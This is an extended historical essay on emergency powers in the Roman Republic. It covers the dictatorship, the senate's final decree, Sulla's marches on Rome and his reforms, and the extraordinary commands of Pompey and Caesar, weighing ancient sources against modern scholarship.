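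The following year the tribune Marcus Pomponius prosecuted Manlius, accusing him of cruelty to the conscripts and to his own son Titus, whom Manlius had sent to work in the country because he spoke badly. Titus visited Pomponius at home, got him alone and threatened to stab him unless he swore to drop the case. Pomponius swore and kept his word.

The official list confirms that Manlius was dictator for driving the nail, but Stephen Oakley, whose commentary on Livy Key to Umbria quotes, doubts the story of the prosecution. So much detail is unlikely to have survived from 362 BC, and Roman writers liked to portray the Manlii as a harsh family. Oakley thinks somebody invented the dictator's severity to fit this reputation. On balance, Wilson accepts that Manlius tried to widen his task and stay in office.

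Cicero instead described the charge as adding a few days to the dictatorship. Wilson points out that a man appointed for such a short ritual can hardly have been accused of exceeding a fixed term such as six months. His offence would have been to stay in office after he had done his duty. Even if the trial never took place, the story shows what later Romans thought a dictator could do wrong.

Wilson treats the case as a demonstration of the rule, because Manlius had to give up his war and resign in disgrace. That is reasonable, but it leaves out that the statement of his task did not stop him by itself. Manlius had only a ceremony to perform, yet he had received enough power to raise an army. The stated task gave the tribunes, who were still in office, a clear reason to object.

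In 331 BC, after convicting about 170 women of poisoning prominent men, the Romans again appointed a dictator to drive a ritual nail, and this one resigned once he had done so.

### Why the Romans stopped naming dictators

After 202 BC the Romans named no dictators for about 120 years, although they had plenty of crises. The simplest explanation is that they were now fighting farther from Rome. Van den Berge points out that a setback in Spain or Greece did not threaten the city as Hannibal had. A promagistrate with a distant provincia could deal with it, and he could hold his command longer than a dictator was supposed to.

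Wilson adds that there could be many promagistrates at once. Because they were fighting abroad, at least one consul could more often be in Rome to hold the elections, a common job for dictators during the wars with Carthage. The ritual nail that dictators drove in times of plague also lost its purpose, as the senate increasingly had priests consult the Sibylline Books, a collection of prophecies, and then organised public prayers and festivals.

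These changes explain why Rome needed fewer dictators, but not why it appointed none during the violence of 133 or 121 BC. Wilson's argument about the senate explains that more convincingly. The leading families had come out of the war with Hannibal used to governing collectively, and they did not want to entrust a serious crisis to one man. The procedure also required a willing consul, and in 133 the consul in Rome refused to act against Tiberius Gracchus.

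Prorogation was more flexible than the dictatorship but lacked one of its safeguards. A dictator was supposed to end his own appointment by finishing his work, while a promagistrate could ask for another year.

### The senate's emergency decree

In 121 BC the senate found a different way to handle a crisis inside the city. Gaius Gracchus, the brother of Tiberius, and his ally Marcus Fulvius Flaccus were leading a violent protest against the repeal of their law to found a colony at Carthage. The senate urged the consul Lucius Opimius to see that the state came to no harm. Opimius took soldiers across the pomerium and attacked the protesters on the Aventine Hill. Gracchus, Flaccus and many of their supporters died.

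Historians call this kind of decree the *senatus consultum ultimum*, or "final decree of the senate", from a phrase of Caesar's. Rome had no police force, courts were slow, and citizens had the right of appeal, so a consul facing an armed crowd had few lawful options. But the senate could not suspend the law. It could only encourage the consul to act and promise to support him if someone prosecuted him later.

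Giving a consul emergency authority was a very different procedure from appointing a dictator, though Machiavelli thought the Romans were simply giving the consul the authority they had once given a dictator.

| | Dictator before 202 BC | Magistrate acting under the decree |
|---|---|---|
| Who acted | A man chosen for the purpose by a consul | Whoever was consul, sometimes with other magistrates |
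| Task | One stated task | To keep the state from harm |
| Additional legal power | A dictator's imperium | None |
| End | Resignation when the task was done | None stated |

A consul could appoint a dictator who was not involved in a quarrel. The senate's emergency decree, the senatus consultum ultimum, left the crisis to the men already in office, who might well have taken sides. It did not identify the enemy or define success, so the consul had to decide both himself. He did not have to resign afterwards, and nobody had to declare the emergency over.

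The main safeguard was a trial after the killing, and its results were unpredictable. Opimius was prosecuted by a tribune in 120 BC and acquitted after citing the decree in his defence. In 100 BC Marius, as consul, used force against the tribune Saturninus and his ally Glaucia. They surrendered after he guaranteed their lives, but a mob killed them. Gaius Rabirius, who had fought on Marius's side, stood trial 37 years later.

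In 63 BC Cicero, as consul, had five members of Catiline's conspiracy executed without trial. The senate had passed the emergency decree and supported the executions, but the prisoners were no longer armed or dangerous. The senate tried to protect Cicero from prosecution, but in 58 BC the tribune Clodius passed a law exiling anyone who had put citizens to death without trial, and Cicero left Rome.

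Cicero's opponents argued about whether a particular crisis had justified such a decree and what the consul could do under it, but they did not generally deny that the senate could pass one. Similar arguments could have arisen about a dictator, but his stated task would at least have narrowed them.

### Machiavelli and his critics

Machiavelli knew that some writers blamed the dictatorship for Roman tyranny. In *The Dictatorial Authority Did Good, and Not Harm, to the Roman Republic*, he replies that Sulla and Caesar would have found another title if this one had not existed, because powerful men can easily get a title but do not owe their power to it.

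Machiavelli argues that every republic needs something like a dictator. Its ordinary institutions are too slow for some emergencies, because each council or magistrate has to wait for others to agree. A republic with no provision for such emergencies must either follow its rules and perish or break them to survive. He thinks that breaking them is harmful even when it works, because people get used to it and someone will later do it for a bad reason. Venice had avoided the problem by authorising a few citizens to decide urgent matters without further consultation.

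Machiavelli argues that the Roman dictatorship was safe because the dictator served for a short time, dealt only with the danger that had led to his appointment, and could not take authority from the senate or the people. He adds that the Romans were not yet corrupt. He also thinks it helped to let the consuls choose the dictator, because having to obey one humiliated them, and people feel a wound less when they inflict it on themselves.

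This is a good argument for the dictatorship, but also a surprisingly good one against the decree that Machiavelli considered its equivalent. Opimius acted outside the ordinary rules, apparently to save the state, and later consuls followed his example, forming the habit Machiavelli warned about.

Many later writers admired the dictatorship for similar reasons. The American political scientist Clinton Rossiter recommended it in 1948 as a starting point for modern emergency government, and the constitutional lawyer Bruce Ackerman wrote that strict formal limits controlled the dictator. Van den Berge replies that historians have shown this view to be untenable. Six dictators stayed in office well past six months without causing controversy. The political theorist Nomi Claire Lazar also identified seven who passed laws that significantly changed the structure of government, which Machiavelli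 had said a dictator could not do.

The second point is a weaker objection than it first appears. Devereaux explains that a dictator had to get his laws through an assembly, so the seven men were reforming the state with the voters' consent. Machiavelli was mainly worried about a dictator who took authority away from the voters.

Van den Berge, following de Wilde, thinks informal restraints mattered more than legal ones. The most important was *fides* (trust or good faith). In *The Dictator's Trust* (2012), de Wilde argues that this duty was essential in preventing dictators from abusing power. *Fides* was both a moral and legal principle and a goddess with a temple on the Capitol. In one famous story, a schoolmaster in the besieged town of Falerii offered his pupils to the Roman general Camillus as hostages. Disgusted, Camillus had the boys whip their teacher back to the town. The townspeople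 were so impressed that they surrendered.

This explanation has two problems. Much of the evidence for *fides* comes from edifying stories like this one, which are even less reliable than the list of dictators. And if Livy is right, ten tribunes restrained Manlius when a sense of trust had not. Custom probably explains why most dictators never needed stopping, but one who did could be stopped because other magistrates remained in office.

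Lazar's broader argument in *The Rule of Law and the Roman Dictatorship* (2009) fits this mixture better. In her view, law is only one of the restraints on power, and even someone with extreme emergency powers is never entirely free of the others. She therefore rejects the sharp choice between the rule of law in normal times and the rule of one man in an emergency.

Some influential theories allow governments to act outside the law in an emergency. The German jurist Carl Schmitt held that in an extreme emergency the law recedes and the government acts outside it. The American legal theorist Oren Gross proposes that officials may break the law when they believe the nation's safety requires it. Van den Berge offers the dictatorship as an alternative, in which principles of justice constrain very wide powers even where no fixed legal limit applies.

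The Romans also tried something close to Gross's proposal with the emergency decree. Opimius and Cicero both acted under it, but Opimius went free and Cicero was exiled, and neither had a clear rule to consult beforehand. Under the older office of dictator, everyone at least knew who was in charge and what he was there to do. But when Sulla revived the title, no living Roman had seen a dictator resign.

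## Sulla, and whether soldiers obeyed the office or the man

Sulla became dictator in 82 BC after twice taking Rome by force. The first time, in 88, he was one of the two consuls, and he and Marius were disputing who lawfully commanded a war. Each could point to a proper Roman procedure, so the soldiers had to choose between them.

### One war, two commanders

Mithridates, the king of Pontus on the Black Sea, had invaded Rome's province of Asia, and Sulla drew the command against him by lot. Sulla already had an army in Campania, south of Rome. The Romans were just finishing the Social War, a revolt of their Italian allies, which they ended partly by making the allies citizens.

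The tribune Publius Sulpicius proposed to spread the new citizens over all thirty-five voting tribes, where they would outnumber the old citizens. In Appian's account, Marius expected the eastern war to be easy and lucrative, wanted the command for himself, and won Sulpicius over with promises. Vervaet, in *Reform, Revolution, Reaction* (2023), describes political quarrels in Rome that eventually drove Sulpicius to ally with Marius.

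Old and new citizens fought in the streets with sticks and stones. As the vote approached, the consuls proclaimed a long public holiday to postpone it. Sulpicius sent supporters to the Forum with hidden daggers, called the holiday illegal and ordered the consuls to end it. In the riot that followed, his men killed the son of Sulla's fellow consul, Quintus Pompeius. Sulla cancelled the holiday and left for his army. Sulpicius then passed his law, and Marius received the command.

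Marius had a respectable case. An assembly's vote was final, and in 107 BC the people had already given him command of the war in Numidia, which the senate had left with Quintus Metellus. Metellus was furious but went home. Marius held no office in 88, but neither had the young Scipio when the voters sent him to Spain.

Sulla could answer that Metellus had been a promagistrate on an extended command, while Sulla was a consul still in his year of office. He had also cancelled the holiday only because armed men were threatening to kill him. When he and Pompeius later controlled the city, they annulled everything Sulpicius had done since they first proclaimed the holiday.

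Korolenkov and Hrustalev (2023) argue that the consuls, Sulla and Pompeius, stirred up the fighting to disrupt the vote and then used it as a pretext for suspending public business. Later historians used Sulla's memoirs, so the surviving accounts may favour him. If Korolenkov and Hrustalev are right, Sulla helped to create the defect in the vote that he complained about.

Rome had nobody who could settle the matter. The senate could only advise, and the assembly was the body whose decision was in dispute.

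### The march on Rome

Sulla called his soldiers together. According to Appian, they were eager to fight Mithridates because they expected plenty of plunder, and they were afraid Marius would enlist other men instead. Sulla complained about how Sulpicius and Marius had treated him and asked the soldiers to be ready for his orders, but he did not dare say what the orders would be. They told him to lead them to Rome. They also killed two officers who had come from the city.

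Sulla set out with six legions. All his senior officers except one quaestor left him because they refused to lead an army against their own country. Three embassies met him on the road, and he told each that he was coming to free Rome from tyrants. He eventually offered to meet the senate, Marius and Sulpicius outside the city and do whatever they agreed. His colleague Pompeius joined him.

The accounts of the last embassy to Sulla differ. In Appian, Marius and Sulpicius sent it in the senate's name to gain time, and asked Sulla to stay about seven kilometres from the city. Plutarch's *Life of Sulla* reports that the senate had voted to give Sulla all his rights. In both versions he agreed to halt but then attacked. If Plutarch is right, the senate had already offered Sulla much of what he was demanding by the time he entered Rome.

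People threw missiles from the rooftops until Sulla threatened to burn their houses. Marius and Sulpicius met him near the Esquiline forum with hastily armed men. Appian calls the fight that followed the first regular battle inside Rome. When Sulla's troops began to give way, he grabbed a standard and went to the front, and they rallied. Marius offered freedom to any slaves who would fight for him, but none came forward, and he fled.

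Sulla publicly punished soldiers who had robbed people on the road. He and Pompeius had about twelve opponents declared public enemies, whom anyone could kill. Sulpicius died this way while still a tribune.

According to Appian, the consuls also proposed that no bill should reach the people before the senate had considered it, and that citizens should vote by centuries, which gave the rich more weight, instead of by tribes. Korolenkov and Hrustalev conclude that the reform never took place. In any case, Sulla's opponents annulled his laws the following year.

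Sulla then sent the army back to Campania and finished his year as consul. Voters elected an opponent of his, Lucius Cornelius Cinna, as one of the consuls for 87, and Sulla accepted the result after making Cinna swear to uphold his measures. Sulla seems to have thought he had used force to correct a single injustice and that the ordinary rules could now apply again.

The consulship did not secure the soldiers' obedience for Sulla's colleague, Pompeius. The people gave him the army of Gnaeus Pompeius Strabo, a distant relation who was commanding in Italy. Strabo received him politely and the next day left the camp as a private citizen. Soldiers then gathered round the consul as if to listen to him and killed him. Strabo came back, expressed his indignation and resumed command. According to an ancient summary of Livy, Strabo had arranged the murder.

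### The consul whom the senate deposed

In 87 BC Cinna broke his oath and revived the plan to spread the new citizens over all the tribes. Appian repeats a rumour that he had taken a bribe of 300 talents to do it. His fellow consul, Gnaeus Octavius, opposed him. After rioters attacked the tribunes who were vetoing the bill, Octavius charged into the Forum with a crowd of supporters and drove Cinna out. Octavius's followers killed many of the new citizens.

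Cinna tried without success to win the help of slaves by offering them freedom, and then went round the nearby towns collecting money and support. The senate declared that he had abandoned the city in danger and incited the slaves, and was therefore neither a consul nor a citizen. Lucius Merula, the priest of Jupiter, replaced him.

Cinna went to another Roman army in Campania and won over its officers. He appeared before the soldiers as consul, then laid down his fasces and told them, in tears, that the people had given him his office and the senate had taken it away without asking them. He asked what their votes would be worth at future elections if they let this pass. He tore his clothes and threw himself on the ground. The soldiers lifted him up, put him back in his official chair and told him, in Appian's words, that "he was consul still". The officers swore the military oath to him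 and then administered it to their men.

Cinna had a stronger legal argument than Sulla. The senate could not appoint a magistrate, and nobody had shown that it could dismiss one. Even Tiberius Gracchus had asked an assembly to remove Octavius in 133 BC. But Cinna was asking a few legions to act for the whole people, and soldiers in a camp were not the centuriate assembly.

The soldiers' decision prevailed. Marius came back from Africa with volunteers, and he and Cinna cut off Rome's food supply. The senate's envoys at first hesitated to recognise Cinna as consul, but the senate soon surrendered to him. His allies killed Octavius and displayed his head in the Forum. Marius became consul for the seventh time in 86 and died within weeks. Cinna was consul every year until 84.

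### The story of the poor man's army

Many historians have explained these events by how Marius recruited his soldiers. In 107 BC he accepted volunteers who owned too little property to qualify for the army. On this account, the legions then filled with poor men who had no farms to return to, depended on their generals for plunder and land, and so were loyal to whoever could provide them. Historians often call such a force a "client army", after the Roman word for a powerful man's dependant.

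Devereaux rejects nearly all of this. Popular generals before Marius had used volunteers when the senate would not let them conscript enough men. Scipio Africanus did so in 205 BC, and Scipio Aemilianus took 4,000 volunteers to Spain in 134. The Romans had also called up men without property in several emergencies, such as the war against the Greek king Pyrrhus in 280. Marius did not continue the experiment. For the northern war he took over an army that another commander had raised by ordinary conscription, and conscription continued long after his death.

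Rewards for soldiers were not new either. Devereaux lists more than a dozen occasions between 201 and 167 BC when generals shared spoils with their men, and the Romans had long settled citizens on conquered land. Regular retirement payments began only under Augustus.

The French historian François Cadiou attacked the same account in *L'armée imaginaire* (2018). He prefers writers who lived close to the events and finds that they mostly describe conscripts. Cicero called soldiers poor, but he used the word for almost anyone below his own class, and some soldiers took their own slaves on campaign. Cadiou is less persuasive when he plays down the veterans' desire for land, given how much land Sulla later had to find for his veterans.

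Cadiou allows an exception for the armies that men without office raised for themselves, as in 87 and 83 BC, which did include volunteers. These forces were probably closer to the client armies of the older theory, but they appeared after the first march on Rome and so cannot have caused it.

Timing also counts against the older explanation. Sulla marched on Rome nineteen years after Marius enlisted his volunteers, and most of Sulla's soldiers had joined up to fight the Italians. In 88 Marius could not find an army to defend him, though he had supposedly taught soldiers to follow whoever paid them.

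### What the soldiers thought they were doing

Morstein-Marx offers a different explanation in his chapter of *Consuls and ‘Res Publica’* (2011) on the consuls' appeals to their armies in 88 and 87. According to a review of the book, he emphasises how much soldiers and citizens respected a consul's status and the legitimacy of his office. On this view, the men who followed Sulla thought they were obeying the consul against a violent faction.

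Cinna's behaviour is the best evidence that the soldiers cared about the office as well as money. If they had cared only about money, he could have promised them some in private. Instead, he staged the loss of his office in front of them and explained why the senate had no right to take it. The men gave him back the chair and the fasces and took a fresh oath. Appian wrote more than two centuries later and must have composed the speech himself, but he is also the source for the soldiers' hopes of plunder in 88, so it would be arbitrary to accept that account and reject this one.

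Pollock (2014), in *The Emergence of the Roman Politically Interventionist Legion in 88 BC*, argues that greed cannot by itself explain why soldiers first marched on Rome in 88, because they had always hoped to profit from war. Pollock also points to their tradition of defying commanders over political and personal grievances, their familiarity with political violence, and the Social War, which had made them less reluctant to fight fellow citizens. Pollock cites their confusion about who legitimately represented the state as background.

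The point about the Social War is especially convincing because that war came immediately before the march. Sulla's soldiers had just spent a couple of years killing Italians who used to serve beside them. A combination of causes is hard to test, but Pollock is surely right that an old motive needs a new circumstance to produce a new result. The soldiers' situation was unusual because they were still in Italy, within reach of Rome, when an assembly threatened to take the command of a lucrative war away from their general.

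The later cases show that respect for the consulship had limits.

| Year | Who was claiming obedience | What the soldiers did |
|---|---|---|
| 88 BC | The consul Sulla, after a law gave his war to Marius | Followed Sulla to Rome |
| 88 BC | The consul Pompeius, sent to take over Strabo's army | Killed Pompeius and stayed with Strabo |
| 87 BC | Cinna, elected consul but deposed by the senate | Declared that he was still consul |
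| 84 BC | The consul Cinna, ordering men across the Adriatic to fight Sulla | Refused and killed Cinna |
| 83 BC | The consul Lucius Scipio, defending Italy against Sulla | Went over to Sulla |

In three of these five cases soldiers killed or deserted a consul. In 84 one of Cinna's lictors, clearing a path for him, hit a man in the way. A soldier hit the lictor back, Cinna ordered the soldier's arrest, and Appian describes the crowd stoning and then stabbing the consul. Some soldiers had already gone home because they did not want to fight other Romans, so disobedience did not always come from greed.

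A consul's title evidently helped him most when he asked for something the soldiers already wanted. Sulla's men wanted to go to Asia, and his office let them believe they were right to insist. The soldiers who killed Pompeius preferred the general they had. Cinna's success in 87 is the hardest to explain by reward alone, because he did not command the army he won over. He had, however, been collecting money and had courted its officers first.

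### Loyalty to an office when its authority is disputed

Even a soldier in 88 BC who was completely loyal to the consulship and indifferent to money would still have had to decide whether Sulpicius's law had validly taken the war away from the consul. The problem was worse in 87, when a soldier who wanted to obey the consuls would first have had to decide who they were, because Octavius, Cinna and Merula all had some claim to the two consulships.

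The soldiers in Histria in 177 BC had faced a much easier question, since the consul Claudius could go back and perform the ceremony he had left out. In 88 no ceremony could have shown whether a vote by frightened citizens was valid, and the soldiers deciding the question had a strong financial interest in the answer.

Sulla's officers seem to have distinguished his right to command the war against Mithridates from his right to march on Rome. Even if he still lawfully held the command, his provincia was in Asia. It gave him no authority to lead legions across the pomerium, and the senate had not passed an emergency decree asking him to do so. An officer could therefore support Sulla's claim to the command and still refuse to march, without deciding whether Sulpicius's law was valid.

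A soldier who reasoned like this would have stayed in camp until the dispute was settled. While he waited, Sulpicius's armed supporters, who controlled the Forum, might well have won. But he would not have treated a disputed command as a reason to attack the city.

### Sulla returns

Sulla spent the next few years fighting Mithridates, although his opponents in Rome had declared him a public enemy. He made peace with the king in 85 BC and let his troops winter in comfort at the expense of the cities of Asia. When the senate offered him safety in an attempt to negotiate, he replied, according to Appian, that with a devoted army he could protect the senators better than they could protect him.

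Sulla landed in southern Italy in 83 with about 40,000 men. The consuls, Gaius Norbanus and Lucius Scipio, began with about 100,000 men in 200 cohorts of 500, and Appian writes that most people sympathised with them. Sulla defeated Norbanus and then tried to reach an agreement with Scipio. When this failed, Scipio's entire army accepted an invitation to change sides, according to the ancient summary of Livy translated in *Livy, Periochae 81-85*. Sulla won the decisive battle just outside Rome's Colline Gate in November 82.

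Sulla's own troops can hardly have believed in 83 that they were obeying the consul, since both consuls were fighting them. The idea of an army loyal to its general is more convincing here than in 88. The soldiers had served under Sulla for about five years, had grown rich with him and feared what the other side would do to them. These reasons are enough to explain their loyalty, however Rome had recruited them.

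### The killings and the dictatorship

Sulla published lists of enemies whom anyone could kill for a reward, a practice called proscription. According to Appian, the first list had about 40 senators and 1,600 *equites*, the wealthy class below the senators. One ancient writer puts the final total at 4,700 names. The state confiscated the victims' property, and their sons and grandsons could not hold office.

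Velleius Paterculus, a historian of the early first century AD, blames the killings on Sulla's dictatorship in the passage translated as *Sulla As Dictator and the Evils of Civil War*. In *Dictator*, Wilson notes that Sulla began them while he was still a proconsul. Appian's narrative supports Wilson, but the proscription lists stayed open for months, so the killing must have continued after Sulla became dictator.

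Sulla became dictator through an improvised procedure. Both consuls of 82 were dead, and in that situation the senate chose an interrex, an official who held office for five days and arranged the election of new consuls. Sulla left the city and let the senate choose Lucius Valerius Flaccus. He then wrote to Flaccus that Rome needed a dictator to serve without a fixed term until the city, Italy and the whole government were stable. Appian adds that Sulla suggested himself at the end of the letter.

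Flaccus put this to the people, and they made Sulla dictator to enact whatever laws he thought best and to set the state in order. Other people could see when an earlier dictator had finished a task such as driving a nail, but only Sulla could decide when the state was in order.

The Romans also ratified everything Sulla had done as consul and proconsul. In the *Life of Sulla*, Plutarch describes this as immunity for past acts, along with the power to kill and to confiscate property in the future. Cicero later wrote in *On the Laws* that a statute allowing a dictator to kill any citizen he liked without trial could not be considered just, even though the people had passed it.

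Sulla used this power to enforce his own rules about offices. Quintus Lucretius Ofella, who had captured the town of Praeneste for him, stood for the consulship without having been quaestor or praetor. Sulla forbade it, and when Ofella kept campaigning, Sulla had him killed in the middle of the Forum. Sulla told the people he had done it because Ofella disobeyed him, and warned them with a story about a farmer who twice stopped ploughing to pick fleas out of his shirt and, when they bit him again, burned the shirt.

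### Laws to prevent another Sulla

Sulla blamed the tribunes for much of the disorder. As dictator he limited their veto and required the senate's approval for their bills. He also barred former tribunes from holding any other office, and Appian reports that ambitious men then avoided the post. The bar was clever because it deterred capable men from becoming tribunes without abolishing the tribunate.

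Sulla required a man to be quaestor before praetor and praetor before consul, with ten years between terms in the same office. In *Cursus Honorum*, the essay collection introduced by Pina Polo (2025), Hans Beck doubts that the Romans ever had a fixed career system, even after the law of 180 BC. If Beck is right, Sulla was tightening a rather loose practice while claiming to restore an old rule.

Sulla filled the depleted senate with about 300 new members and raised the number of quaestors to twenty. Pina Polo explains that twenty former quaestors now entered the senate automatically each year, whereas the censors had previously chosen its members. If each lived another thirty years, the senate would grow to about 600 members, twice its traditional size.

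These numbers made competition for the top offices much harsher. With eight quaestors, six praetors and two consuls a year, three quaestors in four could become praetor and one in four could become consul. With twenty quaestors and eight praetors, those proportions fell to two in five and one in ten. Martin Jehne, another contributor to the collection, observes that candidates in the early second century often ran again after a defeat, while many after Sulla gave up after losing once. Jehne asks whether the cost of campaigning was the reason. Men who had borrowed heavily to run would have had more reason to want a profitable province.

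According to Cicero, Sulla's treason law forbade a governor to leave his province, lead his army out of it, start a war on his own initiative or enter a foreign kingdom without orders from the senate or people. Much of this repeated the Porcian law. Sulla also intended consuls and praetors to spend their year of office in Rome and then govern a province for one more year.

The treason law prohibited almost exactly what Sulla had done in 83 BC, when he brought an army from the East into Italy. But it still relied on a trial after the command had ended. The prospect of a trial gave a governor good reason not to invade a neighbouring kingdom for plunder, but was unlikely to deter him if he meant to capture Rome. If he won, he could have his acts ratified, as Sulla had, and if he lost, he would probably be dead.

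### A private citizen with 120,000 veterans

Sulla was consul again in 80 BC, with Metellus Pius as his colleague, and refused another consulship for 79. He then resigned the dictatorship, which Vervaet dates from November 82 to January 79, more than four times the traditional six months. Appian, who found the resignation astonishing, writes that Sulla offered to explain his actions to anyone who asked, dismissed his lictors and walked about the Forum with a few friends. Appian adds that when a boy once followed him home shouting insults, Sulla bore it calmly and remarked that the boy would stop the next man with such power from giving it up.

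Sulla ran less risk in giving up the dictatorship than Appian's amazement suggests. His power formally ended, but the people who would fight for him did not transfer their loyalty to the new consuls. He had settled the men of twenty-three legions on land across Italy, much of it taken from towns that had opposed him. Appian counts 120,000 veterans. Their ownership of the land depended on Sulla's acts remaining valid, so they had to defend his settlement even after his death. He had also freed more than 10,000 slaves who had belonged to the proscribed. They took his family name, Cornelius, and lived in Rome.

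Sulla's funeral in 78 BC showed how much of his hold over his soldiers remained. Armed veterans came from all over Italy to join the procession, which carried the fasces he had used in office. According to Appian, the priests attended because they feared the soldiers, and some of the mourners feared Sulla's corpse as much as they had feared him alive.

The consul Marcus Aemilius Lepidus had opposed Sulla's public funeral. Within about a year he was himself leading an army towards Rome, despite the treason law, and other commanders defeated him. In 75 BC a new law let former tribunes hold higher offices again, and in 70 the tribunes recovered the right to take bills to the people without the senate's approval. There were still twenty quaestors and eight praetors each year, so far more men were now competing for the two consulships, and the tribunes could ask an assembly to give one of these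 men an enormous command.

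## Pompey, Caesar and offices reshaped for one holder

The first of these enormous commands went to Gnaeus Pompeius (Pompey), whose career had been irregular from the start. In 83 BC, when he was about 23 and held no office, he raised an army and took it to Sulla. The senate later sent him to fight in Spain although he was not yet a senator, and in 70 he became consul without having been quaestor or praetor. Over the next 25 years the Romans made one exception after another for Pompey and Julius Caesar, most of them by lawful vote, and each made the next easier to defend.

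### The command against the pirates

By 67 BC pirates had burned ships in the harbour of Ostia, close to Rome, and were cutting off the city's grain. The tribune Gabinius proposed giving one former consul a three-year command against them, covering the whole Mediterranean and the land around it for about 75 kilometres inland. Rome lay within that distance, although a commander still could not cross the pomerium into the city.

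Plutarch, in *Life of Pompey*, calls Pompey's command an outright monarchy. Its original terms let Pompey choose fifteen legates, or deputies, from the senate, man 200 ships, and take as much money as he wanted from the treasury and the tax collectors. He soon obtained more, for a total of about 500 ships, 120,000 infantry, 5,000 cavalry and 24 legates.

Separate provinciae had usually kept commanders from interfering with each other, but Pompey's overlapped with almost every province on the Mediterranean. The consul Piso, who also governed Transalpine Gaul, refused to let Pompey's officers recruit there. Angry citizens wanted to remove Piso from office, and he kept it only because Pompey asked them to relent.

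In a long speech that Cassius Dio wrote for him, Quintus Catulus, a respected former consul, argues against the bill. He says that Marius and Sulla became dangerous by holding one command after another, and that nobody who has been in power for a long time willingly goes back to ancestral customs. If Rome needs an extra commander, he argues, it can name a dictator for six months. He adds that Pompey will need many deputies because he cannot fight everywhere at once, so the people should choose these men and give them independent authority instead of letting Pompey appoint them.

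*Catulus' Speech in Cassius Dio 36.31–36* warns against treating these as the real Catulus's beliefs. His exchange with the crowd is better attested, because Cicero mentioned it in public the following year. Catulus asked whom they would rely on if something happened to Pompey, and they shouted that they would rely on Catulus.

Pompey won the war. According to Plutarch, he cleared the sea in less than three months and took the surrender of more than 20,000 men, whom he spared. One of the old dictators would have been expected to resign at that point, but Pompey had well over two years of his command left. He stayed in Asia Minor with his forces and reorganised the towns there.

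Pompey's command still met most of the conditions for a secure office. It had an end date, and he could not change its terms without another vote. But it did not meet the condition that someone outside the office can block or punish its holder, because the three-year term took away the senate's yearly chance to replace him, and other governors could not easily resist him.

### The Manilian law

In 66 BC the tribune Gaius Manilius proposed to give Pompey command of the war against Mithridates as well, in place of the commanders already in the East. Pompey would keep his powers at sea. According to Appian, he could also make war and peace as he saw fit.

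Cicero, then praetor, supported the bill in a speech that survives as *De Imperio Cn. Pompei Ad Quirites*. He argued that Pompey was already in the region with an army and could take over another army there. The orator Quintus Hortensius had objected that if one man had to have so much power, Pompey was the best choice, but that no one man should have it. Cicero replied that events had refuted this argument. Hortensius had said the same about the command against the pirates, yet "one law, one man, and one year" had made the Romans masters of the sea again.

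Catulus opposed any break with ancestral precedent. Cicero answered that the Romans had always followed custom in peace and expediency in war. They had relied on Scipio Aemilianus against both Carthage and Numantia, and on Marius against three different enemies. He added that Catulus himself had agreed to many of the earlier innovations in Pompey's career.

Cicero's reply to Catulus is clever, but it also shows the danger of making exceptions, since he was using each one to justify the next. His reply to Hortensius is weaker. The victory over the pirates proved that Pompey was an excellent general, but Hortensius had already conceded that. He was worried about what such power might do to the Republic, and success in a three-month naval campaign could not show that this worry was unfounded.

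Cicero also defended Pompey's wish to have Gabinius as a legate. Some senators objected because Gabinius had proposed the pirate law, which had benefited Pompey, but Cicero thought nobody had a better claim to the post.

Pompey used his freedom in the East to annex Syria and redraw the region's borders. The command therefore failed the condition that the holder cannot alone change the scope of his office. But in 62 BC he landed in Italy and disbanded his army, to the relief of senators who remembered Sulla. His power had ended with his tenure, so Hortensius and Catulus had been wrong about him, at least for the time being.

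### Governing Spain from the outskirts of Rome

Caesar's command in Gaul began with a vote in 59 BC, while he was consul. According to a passage of Dio quoted in Key to Umbria's *Caesar’s Earlier Career*, the people gave him Cisalpine Gaul, in northern Italy, and Illyricum, across the Adriatic, with three legions for five years. The senate added Transalpine Gaul and a fourth legion. In 55 Pompey and Crassus, consuls together for the second time, had a law passed giving Caesar another five years. Pompey received Spain for five years, and Crassus received Syria.

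Crassus went to Syria and died there in 53, fighting the Parthians. Pompey never went to Spain. Cassius Dio writes that Pompey meant to let his legates subdue it while he looked after affairs in Rome and Italy. Two senior legates held the Spanish provinces for him until 49. Brennan calls this the most unusual of the great late Republican commands, though Piso had set a precedent of sorts by controlling Transalpine Gaul from Rome in 67.

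Roman politicians usually had to choose between commanding an army and taking part in politics at home. Pompey could do both as long as he stayed outside the pomerium, and the senate sometimes met outside it so that he could attend. His command also made him immune from prosecution while it lasted, even though he was already at home. This arrangement again failed the condition that someone outside the office can punish its holder, and Pompey did not have to disobey an order for it to fail.

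### Consul without a colleague

Early in 52 BC Rome had no consuls because violence had delayed the elections. Titus Annius Milo, a candidate for consul, had his enemy Clodius killed on the road outside Rome. Clodius was the former tribune who had driven Cicero into exile, and his supporters burned down the senate house while cremating him. Bibulus, whose protests Caesar had ignored when they were both consuls, proposed making Pompey sole consul, and Cato supported the proposal.

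Ancient writers thought the senators chose this strange office to avoid making Pompey dictator. Some modern historians see it mainly as a way out of a deadlock. Pompey held the consulship without a colleague who could veto him, only three years after his last term and while still in command of Spain. He brought in troops, restored order and had Milo tried. After some months his father-in-law, Metellus Scipio, became his colleague.

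The tribunes could still legally veto Pompey. But a dictator in the early Republic would have resigned once order was restored, while Pompey stayed in office for the rest of the year and received five more years of command over Spain.

Pompey also made every other magistrate wait five years before governing a province. Brennan explains that the delay was meant to discourage electoral bribery, because a man who had borrowed heavily to win office could no longer expect to repay his debts from a province the next year. Former magistrates who had refused provinces had to fill the resulting vacancies, which is why Cicero went to Cilicia in 51. In Brennan's view, Pompey also wanted to obstruct Caesar if Caesar won a second consulship.

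Pompey's law let the senate replace Caesar sooner. Under the old system, if the senate reassigned his provinces in the spring of 50, they would go to the consuls yet to be elected for 49, who would not normally leave Rome until that year ended. By January 48 Caesar could be consul again, because ten years would have passed since his first term. The new law let the senate choose someone who had held office years earlier and send him immediately.

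The law partly helped Caesar, who had tribunes on his side. They could veto these new appointments, though they could not veto the naming of provinces for future consuls.

### When did Caesar's command end?

Also in 52 BC, all ten tribunes carried a law allowing Caesar to stand for the consulship without coming to Rome. Pompey and Cicero supported it. Pompey then carried a general law requiring candidates to appear in person, and reportedly added an exemption for Caesar only after the text had been engraved on bronze. Caesar's enemies could therefore question whether the exemption was valid.

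To stand for the consulship in person, Caesar would have had to cross the pomerium and lose his command. If he stood in his absence, he could in principle go straight from his province to the office. But the tribunes' law apparently left unclear whether he could keep his army until the election, which would have mattered a great deal if his command ended first.

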